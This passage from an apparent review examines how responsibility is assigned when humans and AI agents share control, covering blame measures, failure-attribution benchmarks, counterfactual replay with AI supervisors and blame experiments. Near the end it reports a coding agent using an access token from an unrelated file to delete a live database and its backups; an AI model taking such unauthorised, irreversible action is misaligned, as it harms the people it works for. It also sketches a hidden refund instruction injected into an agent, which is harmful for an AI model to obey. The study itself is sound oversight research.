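The top line is the uncertainty about the final decision that remains once we know everything the automation observed and recommended. In the model, only the person can account for this uncertainty.

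Suppose an AI system recommends approving half of all refund requests and refusing the other half, and an employee makes the final decision. The uncertainty about the decision is 1 bit. If the employee overrules 10% of each kind of recommendation, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain once we know the recommendation, so the employee's share of the responsibility is 47%. If the employee overrules only 1% of each kind, that share falls to 8%.

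Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that identifies targets automatically but leaves the final decision to an operator. They assume that the operator is rational, knows how reliable the automation is and has some independent information. The operator's share of responsibility depends mainly on how the operator and the automation compare in *sensitivity*, the ability to tell targets from other objects. The share falls below 20% if the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to 0 if it is more than three times as sensitive. When both are equally sensitive, the share is about 40% to 60% if they are accurate and 60% to 80% if they are not, because the operator has little reason to follow poor recommendations.

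An operator has more influence when they weigh the costs of errors differently from the automation. With automation three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share of responsibility rose from less than 10% to between 40% and 50% when the two used very different thresholds for attacking. It made no difference whether the weapon waited for the operator's approval or fired unless the operator stopped it. That result leaves out time pressure, which would probably matter a great deal if the operator had only two seconds to object.

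Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human to be involved does not ensure that the human has any real influence. This is convincing when the automation is accurate, since a sensible supervisor will usually accept its advice. But a higher share of responsibility is not always better. An employee who ignored the recommendations and tossed a coin for each refund would have a share of 100%. A company could also raise its employees' share by giving them a worse AI system.

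The measure can also miss careful work. Suppose the employee checks every request independently and always reaches the same correct answer as the AI. In this version of the OR case, knowing the recommendation removes all doubt about the decision, so the employee's share is 0, even though the employee would have caught any mistake.

A low average share also does not show who was responsible for one bad decision. If the AI wrongly recommends refusing a refund and the employee agrees, the employee could have prevented the mistake by disagreeing. The employee's degree of responsibility for that refusal, as Chockler and Halpern define it, is therefore 1, even if the employee's share over the whole year is 8%.

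### From causing harm to deserving blame

A surgeon who gives a patient the wrong drug because someone switched the labels is fully responsible in the causal sense, but few people would blame the surgeon. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate *degree of blame*, which takes into account what the actor believed before acting. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives it as an expected value:

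degree of blame = Σ (probability of a situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation)

In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, and nobody knows which one is live. The person with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each shooter believed they had a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

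Suppose a support agent recommends a factory reset when it believes there is a 5% chance the customer has no backup. If the customer's photographs are lost, the agent's degree of responsibility is 1, but its degree of blame is only 0.05. That seems too lenient if the agent could have asked about the backup first. Chockler and Halpern point out that a legal judgment may depend on what someone should have known, not what they did know. If the agent should have asked, and the customer would have said there was no backup, its degree of blame is 1. The formula doesn't specify which beliefs to use, so someone has to decide what the agent was obliged to find out.

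The same applies to predicting what other actors will do. In the sepsis case, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that we might expect a clinician to know how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to it. The clinician would then get 73.5% of the blame for following the AI's advice at step 10. The other 26.5% is the part of the effect that came through the AI's later recommendations. A clinician who had worked with the same AI for years might deserve all of the blame.

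Responsibility also depends on what a person is able to control. Douer and Meyer describe operators whose employers make them answerable for a result without giving them the authority to control it. They distinguish *role responsibility*, the duties that come with a job, from causal responsibility, and warn that the law may hold an operator fully liable for an outcome the operator hardly influenced. But if a company employs someone specifically to catch rare errors, that person still has a duty to look for them, even when the automation is nearly always right.

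Taking duties into account can even reverse which agent gets more blame. In an example from the 2021 comparison by Triantafyllou and colleagues, two drivers collide at a junction, both driving below the speed limit. One ran a stop sign but could have done nothing else to avoid the crash. The other would probably have avoided it by breaking the speed limit. A rule based only on consequences gives more blame to the driver who obeyed the law, because that driver's choice affected whether they crashed. To blame the driver who ran the stop sign, we have to use the traffic rules, which no causal model of the collision contains.

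## Can a log or a replay show whose action caused a failure?

Calculations of responsibility assume that the investigator knows how each actor chooses its actions, but after a failed run an engineer usually has only a log, which lists the messages, tool calls and results in order. *Failure attribution* is the task of naming the actor and the step that caused the failure. A person or a language model can attempt it by reading the log. If all the work was done in software, an engineer can also restore the run to an earlier point, change one action and see whether the run succeeds.

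### Reading the log

Who&When, a benchmark from May 2025, tests how well language models can find the cause of a failure by reading its log. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues report in *CausalFlow* (2026) that the best models named that step only 14.2% of the time.

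Later methods do better. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to divide the log into subtasks, write down what each one should have achieved, and trace errors back through the data and instructions each step relied on. This method identified the right step in 52.0% of the logs from automatically generated systems and 29.3% of those from hand-built ones, and the right agent in about 77% of both. Only 58 logs come from hand-built systems, so a single log changes the results for that group by almost two percentage points.

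The benchmark defines a decisive error as a step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. The earliest such step counts as the root cause. This applies the but-for test to every step, but the annotators and the models infer from the text what would have happened, and nobody runs the test. In one log, a planning agent and a web-browsing agent lose track of the requirement that a place be within a five-minute walk. Wang and colleagues find it unclear whether the planner left something out or the browsing agent was careless.

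*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible attributions, and that earlier tests produced low scores largely because of how the tests work. A model gets no credit for naming a defensible step that the annotators didn't choose, so the 14.2% score partly reflects disagreement with the annotators.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by producing failures with a known cause. It repeats a successful run exactly up to some step, inserts one error and lets the run continue. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the benchmark keeps only the errors that turn success into failure. It contains 12,326 failed runs, based on tasks from 26 other benchmarks.

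If a run had succeeded before an error was inserted into it, there is good reason to blame that error for the failure. But inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make themselves, and a natural failure may not have a single cause. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even with inserted errors, some failures have more than one acceptable answer.

These benchmarks also mostly rest on the assumption that an agent was at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agent had not caused the failure. That makes sense in a study of agents' mistakes, but when control is shared, an investigator first has to find out whether the agent caused the failure.

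*Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) tests this earlier judgment on programming tasks, where either the agent or a defect in the task may be to blame. Agreement among human annotators scored 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best AI judge, which could run the code and its tests, reached 0.83. Weaker models blamed the task too often and gave plausible defences of the agent.

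### Always naming the last step

A rule that ignores a log's contents can sometimes attribute failures more accurately than a model that reads the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always attributes the failure to the last step. In three sets of failed customer-service runs, the rule matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did after reading the runs.

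The rule works because of how Naagarajan and Streif labelled these runs. At each point in a run, they check whether the correct actions would still lead to the right final database. If one of the agent's changes makes that impossible, they label that change the decisive step. If no change does, they label the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end of the run.

Most of the agents gave up. One looked up a customer's details, then transferred them to a human without changing the reservation. In a larger collection of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) contained a change that made success impossible. In the rest, the agent could still have done the job until it stopped, so there was no single step where things went wrong. For failures that do have such a step, always naming the last step works about as well as guessing.

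Part of GPT-4o's low score may therefore come from a different definition of "decisive", since it tended to name an early mistake. When Naagarajan and Streif told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, to name the point where the agent gave up, the model's accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%, still below the rule's 88%.

They generated these three sets of runs themselves, and the shortcut is much less accurate on the Who&When benchmark. Naming the last step is right for 12% of the failures from hand-built systems, and naming the first step is right for 16% of those from automatically generated systems. The 12% is still higher than the benchmark's own best result for the hand-built systems, which was 8.8%. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. Some published methods do well by that measure. One scored 51.6% on the automatically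 generated systems, more than three times the rule's score.

The share of failures with a real decisive step varies widely. It was 2.3% for one agent on retail tasks and 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on the telephone calls of τ²-Bench. When an AND call fails and neither party has done its part, there is no decisive step. The log contains two missing actions and no wrong one, so an annotator who has to name a step can only choose it by convention.

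The other actor also affects what a log appears to show. Naagarajan and Streif tried to detect failed runs by measuring how much the wording of the agent's messages differed from that in successful runs. When GPT-4o played the customer, a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one 80.5% of the time. With a different model as the customer, this fell to 54.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The measure used only the agent's messages, so the customer must have affected it through the agent's replies. There were only 21 and 13 successful runs to compare against, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

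### Restoring the run and changing one action

*Counterfactual replay* tests an explanation by experiment. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use it to measure how well language models diagnose failures. In their simulated online shop, a small language model (the worker) looks up orders, issues refunds and writes e-mails. A program then compares the final records with the correct ones. If the run has failed, a second model reads the whole log, names one step and proposes one action to replace the worker's. The test has five parts:

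1. Starting from the beginning, the program repeats every recorded action before the chosen step and checks that each result matches the log exactly.
2. It carries out the proposed action instead of the worker's.
3. The same worker continues alone from there. Its choices vary, so this happens five times.
4. The program restores the same moment again and repeats the worker's *original* action, followed by five more continuations. This is the placebo.
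5. It subtracts one success rate from the other:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The diagnosing model cannot pass advice to the worker, because the program deletes or shortens any free text in the proposed action.

In one failed run of 44 steps, the worker had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the required e-mail was missing or incomplete. The table shows four of the 13 diagnoses.

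| Step | Replacement action | Successes with it | Successes with the original | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different e-mail | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last row shows why the placebo matters. When the worker repeated its original refund at step 42, it still succeeded in three of five runs, each time because it wrote a better e-mail. Without the placebo, a useless but harmless change at that step would have seemed to repair the failure 60% of the time.

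Other experiments confirm that agents often recover by chance. *MASIF* (2026) restored failed runs and repeated the original step in seven set-ups. In one set-up, repeating the step rescued 42.1% of the failed runs, and correcting it brought no clear further benefit. In four others, correcting the step rescued clearly more runs than repeating it.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) found that starting again without guidance repaired 6.9% of failures, more than either of two methods that gave the agents feedback. In one case, the new run produced the accepted answer of 30%, although its output acknowledged that the required evidence was missing. That run counts as a repair, but it does not show why the original run failed.

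High repair rates are hard to interpret without a placebo. Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 42.7% of failed runs by changing single steps, but on three of their four test sets, they had a language model predict the outcome of the changed run instead of carrying it out. They also hold a step responsible if any one of three replacements leads to success. If an agent would recover one time in five anyway, at least one of three attempts would succeed 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

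### What 13 models could repair

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures that the worker made consistently. They included a failure only if the worker failed at least two of three new attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five replays of its original action from an early point. The results therefore do not cover occasional slips, which are harder to study by replay because the agent often gets the step right the next time.

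xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval +40 to +63), and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order of the models means little. The order also depends on the settings, because the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Haiku scored +47.4, which would have put it fourth.

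The ranking is less certain than the finding that current models can repair about half of these failures with a single action. To make these repairs, the models also need to choose the right step. When Canale and Soulis made OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol always replace the last action, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

Agreement about where a run went wrong also doesn't guarantee a successful repair in replay. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models on 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked only eighth at repairing them. Two models can name the same step and propose different actions there, as the two order look-ups in the table show.

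In a second test, five models had to prevent failures as they happened. They monitored the 62 failed runs and 25 successful ones without being told how each would end. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervising model could allow the action or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. The same replay procedure measured the effect.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it diagnosed the failures afterwards, but only +30.6 when it supervised the same runs. It often stepped in early, and 81% of its interventions made the worker read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The worker then still had to make the important decision itself and could repeat its mistake. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, scored +43.5 as a supervisor.

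Canale and Soulis could compare both skills in four models, and only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a reliable difference. That result is still a reason for caution when judging an overseer from a log. Someone who knows the run failed can search for the mistake, but the overseer had to recognise it among many ordinary actions.

### When two mistakes combine

When a failure has two separate causes, replacing one action at a time can miss both. If a worker refunds the wrong amount and also emails the wrong customer, correcting one mistake leaves the other, unless the worker happens to avoid it on the new attempt. Both steps may therefore get a causal repair of 0, as in the OR case under the but-for test. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model produced a repair, and Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

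*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes how to divide the credit between such steps. The method treats the run as a structural causal model and doesn't require anyone to propose a correct action. The agent chooses again at one step, with the same model and settings, and continues from there. If, over many repetitions, these new runs fail less often than runs that keep the original choice, that choice made failure more likely.

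One difficulty is that choosing again at an early step also means choosing again at every later one. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and the agent falls for it 40% of the time. In a recorded failure, it looks up the order, decides on the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Repeating the run from each step would give these results:

| The agent chooses again from | Reruns that fail |
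|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 40% |
| Deciding on the refund | 40% |
| Issuing the refund | 100% |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because redoing the lookup makes the agent decide again. Shah therefore names the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. In this case, that step is the decision, not the tool call that carried it out.

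When a failure requires two mistakes, the method uses the Shapley value. In Shah's test, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each does so 30% of the time. With fresh choices at both steps, the outcome is bad in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of runs. With both recorded mistakes kept in place, it is bad in 100% of runs. The Shapley value splits this increase of 91 percentage points between the two steps.

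Keeping one mistake in place raises the failure rate from 9% to 30% if it is added first, and from 30% to 100% if it is added second. These increases of 21 and 70 points average 45.5, which is each step's share of the total rise of 91 points. The program estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps, and almost none for a third step that had no effect. Redoing the choice at one step at a time would assign 91 points to the first step and 70 to the second, which add up to 161, far more than the total rise.

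This is good evidence that the calculation works, because the correct answer was known in advance. But Shah validated it only on small synthetic models and left out real tools with side effects. An agent that sends a real e-mail cannot take it back before the next repetition. A log of 66 steps, the average in ReplayRCA, would also need very many repetitions.

### Restoring the same moment

All these methods depend on restoring the earlier moment correctly, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that this can easily go wrong. They saved snapshots of 24 states in a software test where tool calls fail at random, as calls to real services sometimes do. A simple program with a fixed plan then continued from each state. A check found the restored copies identical to the snapshots, but they still diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did.

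The snapshots had left out the run's position in its random-number sequence. A computer usually takes its random numbers from a long sequence fixed by a starting value, the seed. The live run was already partway through this sequence, but the restored copies started again from the beginning. A tool call that failed in the live run could therefore succeed in a copy. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position in the sequence, none of the 24 states diverged.

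Comparing restored copies with each other would not have revealed the error. Five copies of the same snapshot agreed in all 24 states because they all restarted the sequence at the same wrong place. Finding the error requires comparing a copy with the original run or with a separate faithful repetition of it.

This does not undermine ReplayRCA's results. ReplayRCA rebuilds each state by repeating the recorded actions, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that states rebuilt this way matched the live run in all 24 cases. The simulated shop also has no random tool failures. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own test, the divergences never changed the final result, because the program repeated failed calls until they worked. The researchers did not measure whether such differences would change what a language model does next.

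The problem is more serious when the failure may have been bad luck. If a run failed because a tool broke down at random, and the tool works in the restored copy, an investigator could wrongly credit the replay's success to the action they changed. A placebo restored in the same way would often succeed too, which would show that the new action wasn't needed, but not that the breakdown caused the original failure.

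Language models also add randomness. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a commercially hosted model identical requests from τ²-Bench with the same seed, it reproduced none of four replies, while a model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 replies. For agents that use hosted models, a replay may therefore show only how often a change would have helped, not whether it would have made a particular run succeed.

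Screens and websites are another source of drift. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) replayed agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, and found that a replay could diverge from the recorded run, for example because of timing. It tried each replay up to three times and excluded the cases where every attempt failed. If failures that depend on timing are the hardest to replay, excluding them will make timing seem a rarer cause than it is.

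### When one of the actors is a person

No customer takes part in ReplayRCA, and the worker's instructions state that nobody will answer questions. To replay a support call, engineers could restore the account and perhaps the phone's settings, but they could not return the customer to their earlier state.

A replay can reuse the customer's recorded replies only while they still fit the conversation. Suppose the agent originally asked a customer to check the settings, and the customer answered, "They look fine." If the replay instead has the agent ask whether there is a small aeroplane at the top of the screen, the recorded reply doesn't answer the question. From then on, the replay needs a model of the customer to generate replies.

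A model that acts only when asked, like the simulated customers in τ²-Bench, can distort the placebo. If a call failed because the agent never asked for a restart, some real customers would still restart after the original message, but these simulated ones never would. The replay would then overstate how much the agent's omission mattered.

Part of the customer's influence is easier to test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restoring the world exactly and changing only the history the agent sees. If a customer wrongly claimed to have restarted the phone, engineers could replace that claim with a true one and see what the agent does next. They would not need a model of the customer until the agent had sent its next message. The effect of a false claim depends on its apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved identical wrong statements between a model's own reasoning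 and other sources, such as the user or a tool. The share of statements that models explicitly corrected changed by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Even a perfect replay might not reveal the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of a worker that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or correcting the amount at step 40 can repair the run. Both count under their score, which measures whether an intervention works. Someone who wants to know why the worker got the amount wrong would need to look at step 5.

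With two actors, one can make the original mistake while changing the other's action prevents the failure. Suppose a customer switches off mobile data by accident, and the agent later ends the call without checking the connection. Replacing the agent's last action with a request to check might prevent the failure in almost every rerun, so the agent's step would get a high causal repair score. If the investigator can replace only the agent's actions, as in ReplayRCA, the customer's slip would get no score. If the investigator could replace the customer's actions too, undoing the slip might score just as highly. The replay would then show two ways to prevent the failure without establishing who was responsible for it.

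## Whom do people blame when a human and a machine share control?

Most people who hear about an accident decide whom to blame without the replays or causal models that can show which actions would have prevented it. In experiments, people mainly blame whoever made the harmful choice. When a human and a machine make the same mistake, people tend to blame the human more, though the difference may be small.

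### A car with two drivers

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people in the United States to judge imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a second driver, whose job was to watch and correct mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. With Tesla's Autopilot, for example, the machine drives and the human watches, while Toyota's Guardian reverses the roles.

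In a *bad intervention*, the main driver rightly stays in lane, but the second driver swerves and hits a pedestrian. In a *missed intervention*, a pedestrian is ahead, the main driver stays in lane, and the second driver does nothing, although swerving would have harmed nobody. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

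After a bad intervention, participants blamed the driver who had swerved. A machine that swerved scored 78 and a human who did so scored 83, while the other driver scored less than 25. The missed interventions gave a different result. These are the average ratings from an experiment with 779 people, where "machine" means either the car or its manufacturer:

| Who controls the car | Human's score | Machine's score |
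|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human drives, machine watches | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine drives, human watches | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

Sharing control with a human lowered the machine's score by 16 or 27 points, but sharing control with a machine lowered the human's by only three to six. Part of the machine's drop may come from having any second driver. In another experiment, with 786 people, two machines sharing a car scored about 68 each, but a machine sharing with a human scored 57 as the main driver and 53 as the second.

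The death depended equally on both drivers, so that cannot explain this difference. Either driver could have prevented the death alone, which gives each a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's rule. Participants also rated the human and the machine as equally competent.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) is the journal version of the work and adds two experiments. The table shows how many more points the human received than the machine after a missed intervention.

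| Participants who judged shared-control cars | Story | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 786 online workers | Short description | 16.9 |
| 382 online workers | Short description | 17.5 |
| 389 online workers | Short description, with a choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 375 online workers | Imitation news article | 10.7 |
| 2,000 people, representative of the US population | Imitation news article | 2.6 |

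The human received more blame in all five experiments, but the difference was smallest in the largest and most representative sample. The last two experiments used the same articles, so the fall from 10.7 points to 2.6 is probably due to the different participants. Neither experiment included a fully automated car, so the evidence that the machine's score drops sharply when a human shares control comes only from the online workers.

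Other studies of vehicles disagree about who gets more blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites two in which people blamed automated vehicles more than humans. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. It also cites a study in which people held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible because the occupants should have foreseen the danger.

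### When an AI agent chooses the method

Carro and Lagnado studied similar judgments about AI agents. In their stories, a human and an AI system both contribute to a theft from bank accounts. At least 50 people read each version and rated each party's blame, again from 0 to 100.

| Story | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to hack banks | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
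| AI decides both to seek money and to hack banks | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells the human to hack banks | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack banks | 94 | 26 |

When only one party chose the crime, people blamed that party more, but they judged humans more harshly than AIs for the same choice. A human who decided to hack banks scored 94, and an AI scored 74. A human who ordered the crime scored 87, and an AI scored 57. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse. The exact differences are uncertain because the researchers recruited the participants for the last two stories separately, and those participants were about seven years older on average.

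Blame on the user also depended on who else was in the story. People rated the user as less of a cause when the story added a developer who had skipped safety tests, even though the user in this version had also left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. In another version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The two parts scored 70 and 79 for blame, while blame on the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing and the AI was only described in more detail.

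People in these experiments could assign any share of the blame to the AI, but a court cannot assign it any, because an AI system is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to the blame when the AI cannot legally bear it. In the study, 199 people in the United States acted as jurors, and each divided 100% of the fault in two of four stories. In one story, an AI system deletes a business's data without asking, after the victim has ignored two emails recommending backups.

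At first, participants could assign fault to the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some to the AI in at least one story. The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Three participants had begun with the same division in a story about a leaked manuscript but changed it in different ways:

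| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A transferred the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion, and participant C moved blame from the company to the victim and the user. In 73% of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user, but that figure includes people like participant B, who may not have meant to spare the company. Only 27% gave the victim or the user more than a proportional share. The experiment can't rule out that some of these people simply changed their minds, because it had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing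 about the legal rule.

### One robot with two names

Designers can also change who seems to be acting without changing what the machine does. In *Meet My Sidekick!*, Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented the same robot in three ways, each to 12 people. In the first, the robot was a single character called Ping. In the second, two characters, Ping and Pong, jointly controlled the whole body. In the third, Ping controlled the head and wheeled base, and Pong controlled the arm and gripper. The two characters differed in little more than their names, voice pitch and how they referred to themselves.

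The robot made scripted mistakes in two tasks. While sorting its own blocks, it failed to pick one up and dropped another. While arranging blocks with the participant, it swept them all off the table. Participants then said who was to blame.

| Task | Presentation | Pong | Both | Ping or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Separate parts | 8 of 12 | – | – |
| Sorting | Joint control | – | 8 of 12 | – |
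| Arranging | Separate parts | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Arranging | Joint control | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

For sorting, Moore and colleagues give only the most common answer in the text. The presentation made a statistically significant difference in sorting (p = 0.04) but not in arranging (p = 0.29). These results don't show that the presentation matters in only one task, because the number of people who gave the most common answer differs between the tasks by only one in each group. If 8 of 12 people blame Pong, the true share among similar people could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. The sorting result would also lose significance after the usual correction for testing two tasks.

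Four participants also seem to have confused Ping with Pong, and the sweep in the arranging task used both the base and the gripper, so blaming both characters was reasonable. At most, the study suggests that names and voices can affect blame, and a larger experiment would need to confirm this. Moore and colleagues propose that designers assign a minor character the tasks a robot often fails at, so that people keep trusting the rest of the robot. If this works, a manufacturer could also use it to direct blame at a character that exists only in the script.

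### Feeling in control

The person at the controls may judge their own part differently than an observer would. Psychologists use the term *sense of agency* for the experience of changing the world through one's own actions. According to the comparator model, people compare the result they expected from an action with the actual result, and a noticeable mismatch weakens this sense.

Researchers can measure the feeling of control with a questionnaire, which records what people conclude about their control. They can also measure it indirectly by asking people to estimate the delay between using a control and seeing something move. People tend to underestimate this delay when they caused the movement themselves, an effect called *intentional binding*.

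In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people steer a robot arm towards a can with a joystick while a program blended in its own commands. As the weight α given to the program's commands rose, the arm took a shorter path, but people reported on a questionnaire that they felt less in control, even though the arm moved only while they were using the joystick.

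Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could monitor part of a person's sense of agency by measuring the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm moves. A large angle was associated with a weak sense of control. This fits the comparator model, but they did not test the measure against intentional binding.

Participants could also set α themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. The average setting was close to 0.5 in just over half of the trials, but many people may have left the dial where it started. Most participants were under 25, and Collier and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to people with disabilities, who are the main users of such robots.

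Automation can weaken people's sense of agency, but Collier and colleagues cite four studies in which it had the opposite effect, including one in which people credited themselves with an improvement even though they knew they had received help. An operator's own account is weak evidence of who caused a result, because people can feel responsible for what the machine did, or feel uninvolved when their own commands still affected the result.

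### The moral crumple zone

An operator who had little control may still get most of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the operators what was happening, and they shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this explanation left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters.

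Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish adds that pilots who spend long hours monitoring an autopilot get less practice for this kind of emergency.

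Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technician could not see the malfunction, and the public heard about the accidents only after investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

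These cases show that this can happen, but not how often, since Elish chose them to illustrate the idea. The experiments only partly support it. In the missed interventions, the human watching the car received more blame than the machine driving it, but that human could have prevented the death, so the result doesn't show how people blame someone with little control. The passenger in the fully automated car is a better test, with a blame score of 32.6 despite having made no driving decisions. But the manufacturer of an ordinary car scored 36.3 when the human driver made the mistake, so people seem to assign some blame to anyone connected with a crash.

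The results from the theft stories are similarly mixed. A user who had chosen neither the goal nor the method still scored 49, which fits Elish's idea, but the AI scored 73. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants criticised an AI's conduct but also faulted the human for not walking away, and some blamed the developer. People do blame machines when they have the chance, but the mock jurors suggest one way a moral crumple zone could still form. If a procedure doesn't allow people to assign blame to the machine, some of the machine's share may go to the user or the victim instead of the company.

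### Juries, managers and investigators

In short stories, unlike in real accidents, researchers can replace a human with a machine and keep everything else the same, so any change in blame must be due to who acted. But the stories also tell participants what each party did, which is often the main dispute after a real crash. Resolving that dispute may depend on details the stories leave out, such as whether the person watching had half a second or half a minute to react.

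Awad and Levine expect juries to go too easy on carmakers when both drivers make mistakes, and suggest national safety rules instead. A difference of 2.6 points out of 100 in their representative sample is weak support for that prediction. They note that people may judge others in imaginary cases fairly similarly to how they judge them in real ones, but that emotional details and other people's opinions would affect reactions to a real crash.

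The mock jurors' task was somewhat closer to a trial. Nguyen and colleagues first taught them to consider whether each party had taken reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether anyone could have foreseen it. Most of them later learned of a legal rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change the victim's compensation. Of their 258 answers, 10 then crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not heard of such a rule. Their views of fault were therefore fairly stable even when compensation depended on them. But they decided alone after reading a paragraph, whereas a real jury hears evidence from both sides and has to agree on a verdict.

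None of these experiments tested managers, who may have chosen the AI system and so have a reason to blame the employee using it, or professional investigators, who can examine logs and equipment. Expertise may not remove the tendency to focus on the operator. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island identified problems throughout the plant's organisation, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

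## How has responsibility been assigned after real incidents?

Most of the facts about a real incident, unlike those about an experiment, come from the parties involved, who have reasons to present them in their own favour. Of four recent cases, only a fatal crash in Florida has reached a jury, which assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver. In the other three, a customer blamed his suppliers, Amazon blamed user error, and Anthropic first blamed its test set-up, then concluded that its models had also behaved badly.

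### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, had Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working in the company's staging environment, where programmers try out changes before customers see them. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reconstructs what happened next, using Crane's post and an interview with him. The agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. A single command then deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds while Crane watched.

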